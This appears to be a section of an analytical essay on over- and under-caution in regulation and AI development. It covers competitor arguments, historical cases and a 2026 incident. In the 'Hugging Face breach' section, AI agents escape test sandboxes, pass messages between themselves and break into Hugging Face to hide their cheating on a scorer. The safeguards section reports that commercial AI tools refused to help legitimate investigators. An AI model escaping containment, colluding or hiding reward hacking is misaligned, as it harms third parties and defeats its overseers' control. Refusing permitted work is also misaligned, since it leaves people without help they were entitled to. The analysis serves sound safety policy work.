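A developer may argue for going ahead even when it knows its safety case is inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its safety standards regardless of what others do. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may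 adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

The argument that a pause would increase the total risk by helping a careless rival is sometimes correct, but it needs evidence. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent and both companies proceed, the combined chance is 6.9%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, it is 5%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk above 6.9%, perhaps because the rival gains customers and hires the careful company's staff. A developer making this argument should have to estimate that effect, since a vague reference to competition could excuse any release.

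Under Anthropic's policy, if the company relies heavily on the risk that others already pose to justify its own, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge a high absolute risk even when it thinks its own contribution is small.

The conditions under which Anthropic promises to delay are much harder to satisfy. One applies if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. The other applies if it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Companies keep their plans secret, so Anthropic will often have neither kind of evidence and be bound by neither promise. Doubt about competitors therefore favours going ahead, whereas under the company's 2025 policy doubt about a model's dangers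 favoured safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Recent events suggest that AI companies can withstand short delays. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Altman and Brockman later said that this had "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest, to improve its security and the model's behaviour. These delays make it harder to argue that a company can't stop for two months, though neither is evidence that it could stop for two years.

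Amodei rejects a longer pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build very powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to a pause by one company or country, but a much weaker one to a pause that included those states, if other countries could verify it. His other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That companies can build AI safely is the claim a safety case is supposed to establish.

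A common rule would address the competitor argument better than voluntary pauses, because each company would know that its rivals faced the same test. Until there is one, each developer decides for itself whether it has done enough. Anthropic, for example, says it will delay training further if it decides in January that its improvements are insufficient.

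## What have over-caution and under-caution cost?

Applying the cost-based rule requires a figure for the harm done by each kind of mistake. The examples so far have mostly used invented figures, but there are some real ones from past cases. Critics of precaution cite products that regulators restricted for no good reason, while its supporters cite dangers that regulators ignored for decades. Both kinds of mistake have killed people, but researchers have measured them in such different ways that it is hard to say which has done more harm.

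### Counting false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) is the main attempt to count regulators' false alarms. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting, and judged only four to be false alarms.

To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then the scientific journals. They sorted the cases as follows:

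| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard existed and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised concerns but regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one harm and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
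| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | Regulators acted and the risk turned out not to exist | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned on a large scale.

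Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count can't support that. It depends heavily on their standard of evidence, which gives regulators the benefit of the doubt. Excluding the 32 unresolved cases leaves four false alarms and 28 real risks, so one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the unresolved cases were also false alarms, the share would be 20 of 64, almost a third.

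Regulators can also overreact to a real risk. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain highly sensitive forests, although the American research programme they cite found no known harm to most forests. The classification is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the controls were worth their cost. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that the underlying study had called some risks real on weak grounds, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

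Scientists also rarely keep testing things that regulators have banned. A company has little reason to pay for studies of a product it can't sell, and researchers have no users whose health they could follow. Saccharin stayed on the American market with a warning label, and scientists studied it until most of them agreed that the way it caused cancer in rats did not apply to people. If regulators had banned it completely, that question might still be unresolved.

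The 88 cases also come from complaints, mostly in a few books and articles, so they can't show how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner say false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they didn't count missed dangers by the same method. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

They also lacked full figures for the benefits people missed. For food irradiation, they cite an estimate that treating just 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. They reply that better hygiene might have achieved the same result. That is possible, but the people who became ill from contaminated chicken in the meantime were protected by neither irradiation nor better hygiene.

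### A false alarm can be a reasonable decision

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu made 12 soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million Americans received one before officials suspended the campaign in December. The epidemic never came, and by December the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one person per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated.

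According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. A 3.5% chance of a similar pandemic would have justified spending $135 million on a vaccine that could prevent all of the economic loss, or a 7% chance if the vaccine could prevent half. Ford's advisers had good reasons to think the chance was higher than that, so the decision may have been sound even though the pandemic never came.

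They may still have missed a better option. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Stockpiling would have preserved most of the protection at a known price without exposing anyone to the side effects.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

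After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one by one for inspection, and operators could not restart them until the authorities were satisfied that the reactors were safe. This in effect applied a rule-out standard to the whole industry, and by May 2012 no reactor in Japan was running.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped nuclear production. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used regional differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use, and how lower use affected deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about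 4,600. They compared their figure with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

The price of imported fuel also changed in those years, and the government urged people to save electricity, so the estimate depends on separating these effects from those of the shutdown. It also leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuel caused. Counting them would raise the estimate of the shutdown's harm.

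The comparison with the accident is more misleading. Closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, so the relevant comparison is with the deaths that another accident might have caused. Counting only the 21 cities, the shutdown would have saved lives on balance if it prevented about one more accident as deadly as Fukushima within four years, or if it removed a 1% chance of an accident 100 times as deadly. The first condition seems very unlikely to have been met, but people who feared a much worse accident near Tokyo could have defended the second.

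The abstract of the published version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), leaves out the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. The central finding remains that a precaution can kill people by raising their heating bills. Some of the deaths were avoidable even without restarting a reactor, because the government could have paid part of poorer households' bills in winter.

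### The AstraZeneca pause

In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries, including Germany, France and Italy, stopped giving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed within days. By 22 March the agency had received 86 reports of two rare kinds of clot, 18 of them fatal, after about 25 million people had been vaccinated. That is about 0.7 reported deaths per million people vaccinated.

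The physicist Davide Faranda and his colleagues simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in France and Italy with and without a pause in vaccination. In the simulations, the additional COVID-19 deaths caused by the pause greatly outnumbered deaths from vaccine-related clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about side effects. The researchers described their results as rough estimates because they had to assume how fast the virus would spread and how many doses the pause would delay.

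A simpler calculation shows why age matters. Suppose a million people over 70 each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching the virus in a given week and dying of it, and the vaccine prevents 80% of such deaths. Delaying vaccination by a week then leads to about 40 deaths, while vaccinating them causes fewer than one death at the reported rate. If the chance for healthy people in their twenties is 1 in 2 million, the same delay leads to about 0.4 deaths per million, which is no more than the vaccine's own risk. Later data suggested that the clot risk was higher than the first reports implied, especially in younger adults.

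The investigation was useful because it led several countries to restrict the vaccine to older people, but regulators could have let vaccination of older people continue while they investigated.

The pause may also have damaged public trust. In YouGov polls, the share of French people who thought the vaccine unsafe rose from 43% in February to 61% in March. The polls can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the news about deaths, and continuing to vaccinate might have damaged trust too.

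Hansen and Tickner would probably classify this as a risk-risk trade-off rather than a false alarm, because the clots were real. Their count of false alarms can therefore leave out a precaution that caused many more deaths than it prevented.

### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws on case studies of when the first credible scientific warning of a hazard came and what regulators did about it. For asbestos, the first warning came in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was harming workers. In 1930 a government study found that about two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry.

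Researchers established the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1955. By 1960 South African doctors had connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning.

One inspector's observations in 1898 would have justified further investigation and better ventilation, which was much cheaper than a ban. But they were limited evidence, and asbestos also protected people from fire, so this history doesn't show that Britain should have banned it then. By the 1960s the case for a ban was far stronger. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims and €19 billion less in building and compensation costs. That is roughly 1,200 victims for each year of delay, whereas the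 highest estimate for the nine-year benzene delay was 490 deaths in total.

The 1965 date is a fair choice, because the link with mesothelioma was then plausible but not yet proven. But the estimate assumes that builders could have found adequate substitutes at the time. If the substitutes had also been dangerous, the ban would have saved fewer people.

Delay was especially harmful because asbestos diseases take decades to appear. A regulator who waited for a clear rise in deaths would have seen the effects of exposure from 30 years earlier, too late to protect the people exposed since then.

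Asbestos is strong evidence that under-caution can be disastrous, but weaker evidence of how often it is. The agency's first volume contained only cases of ignored early warnings that proved right. According to Hansen and Tickner, its editors invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. A fair estimate of how often early warnings are right would also have to include the forgotten warnings that were wrong.

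### Waiting for a safer car

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what Americans might lose by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over the long run, the early start saved more lives in every combination, and in many by more than half a million.

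Very few of the lives saved come from the first 10% improvement in safety. About 37,000 people were dying on American roads each year, so if self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. The large savings come later, when the cars are both common and much safer, and a long wait delays that stage.

The result therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve after release and on the public accepting them after the first fatal crashes. If an early disaster turned people against the technology for 20 years, the cautious policy could save more lives.

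The model also assumes that a regulator can know how safe the cars are. Human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car maker would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse. If the cars were really 10% safer, it would take roughly 25 billion miles to show that they were safer at all, because such a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. A regulator who demanded that evidence before release would in practice be choosing to delay the cars. Less serious crashes are more common and would provide evidence sooner, so a limited release would make more sense.

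The study is a good guide for AI products whose mistakes harm a few people at a time, such as a program that reads medical scans. For these products, as in the drug-approval study, deaths from acting too soon can be compared with deaths from acting too late. The study is a poor guide for the biology model, because gradual improvement can't make up for a first failure that kills a million people, and there is no yearly toll of such disasters that a slightly safer model would reduce.

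### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest case of under-caution in AI so far happened during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models off the internet. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents running on those models escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data.

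OpenAI had good reason to expect the sandbox to hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" it, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. The company also expected agents working on separate tasks to remain separate, but they found ways to leave messages for one another. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had left off most of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, and it did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. Its control argument therefore depended on a single control, the sandbox.

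METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. Some refused to take part. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could hide their cheating. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

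The independent investigators looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents overloaded a shared service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing. It did not learn until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents were responsible.

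The staff on duty in June were in effect applying a rule-in standard. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most serious alerts, so staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The relative costs of the two errors make this easy to justify. If an unnecessary pause costs $10,000 and a breach costs $10 million, pausing is better whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.1%.

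The damage was serious but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, Axios reports. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed training and moved staff to security work, at what it calls "significant cost".

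Legal costs may follow. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and a public interest law group has sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the lawsuit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, but that figure was not an estimate of the damage. There does not seem to be a public estimate of the total cost.

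Better safeguards were available at the time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the setup used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. Both estimates benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI now knows what to look for. Even if they are several times too optimistic, the monitoring would have been worth including.

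Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that some security researchers blamed the incident on human error in setting up the test environment, not on a new kind of danger. That would make the incident less surprising, but the containment argument would be no stronger, because it would have relied on a badly configured sandbox. Ord and colleagues warned that most of the risk may lie in the chance that a safety argument has a flaw like this.

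### What do AI safeguards cost?

The same incident also involved over-caution. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Jacobs reports that the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own computers, to review more than 17,000 actions. A company without the skill to run its own model would not have had that help.

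Anthropic has published some of the best measurements of the drawbacks of such filters. In early 2025 it reported that a version of its classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version refused 0.05% and needed about 1% more computing. A safeguard's drawbacks can therefore shrink quickly once a company has a reason to reduce them, and an early estimate may greatly overstate how large they will be in the long run.

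A service can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse a small group of users often. Suppose it refuses 0.05% of all requests, and every refused request comes from biologists, who make 1% of the total. Biologists then have 5% of their requests refused. The broader biology filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5 probably refuse a larger share of biologists' requests than that. A refusal may take a minute of a student's time or delay a vaccine, and the refusal rate counts both equally.

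The computing cost is easier to compare with the possible harm. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and a filter adds 1% to that, or $100 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the filter would prevent 90% of them, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the filter is above 1 in 9,000. This leaves out the cost of wrongly refused requests, which could easily be larger than the computing cost.

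The harm from research delays is the hardest to measure. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after it published its report on the breach. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well. In each case the public went without a better model for some weeks or months, but nobody knows how much good that model would have done. A delay also has some benefit if staff use it to fix problems that would have caused a longer interruption later.

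### Mistakes that leave no record

Neither kind of mistake leaves a complete record. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 systems. It bans 40, 30 of which are safe, and permits 60, three of which are dangerous. After ten years, the three dangerous systems have caused harm and everyone knows about them. Nobody knows that 30 of the banned systems were safe, because nobody was allowed to use them. A historian would count three mistakes of under-caution and none of over-caution, although over-caution was ten times as common.

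The historian would also miss the regulator's successes. Ten of the banned systems would have caused harm, but there are no victims to count, and later critics may cite the absence of harm as proof that the bans were unnecessary. A filter's success in stopping a biological attack can also go unnoticed, because the attacker may give up without telling anyone, while every user whose harmless question it blocked can complain.

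Developers and regulators can collect some of the missing evidence. Developers can run a stricter filter without letting it block anything, then ask experts how many of the requests it flagged were dangerous. They can also give vetted researchers access to a restricted model and record what they achieve with it. Regulators can set a date for reviewing each ban and pay for the studies that a manufacturer no longer has a reason to fund. These measures would reveal more about the harm from over-caution than about disasters that never happened.

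We could learn little about unprecedented hazards from even a complete record of ordinary ones. Suppose that of 10,000 hazards, 9,999 cost $10 million each and one costs $1 trillion. That one hazard accounts for 91% of the total loss, but a random sample of 88 would have less than a 1% chance of including it. A researcher using such a sample would usually estimate the average loss at $10 million, when the true average is $110 million.

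After asbestos, flu vaccines and the Hugging Face breach, people could still count the damage and change the rules. If a danger might leave no one able to do that, we can't estimate the size or probability of the loss from past mistakes. We have to rely on arguments about how the disaster could happen, and those arguments may be wrong in ways that no earlier case has revealed.
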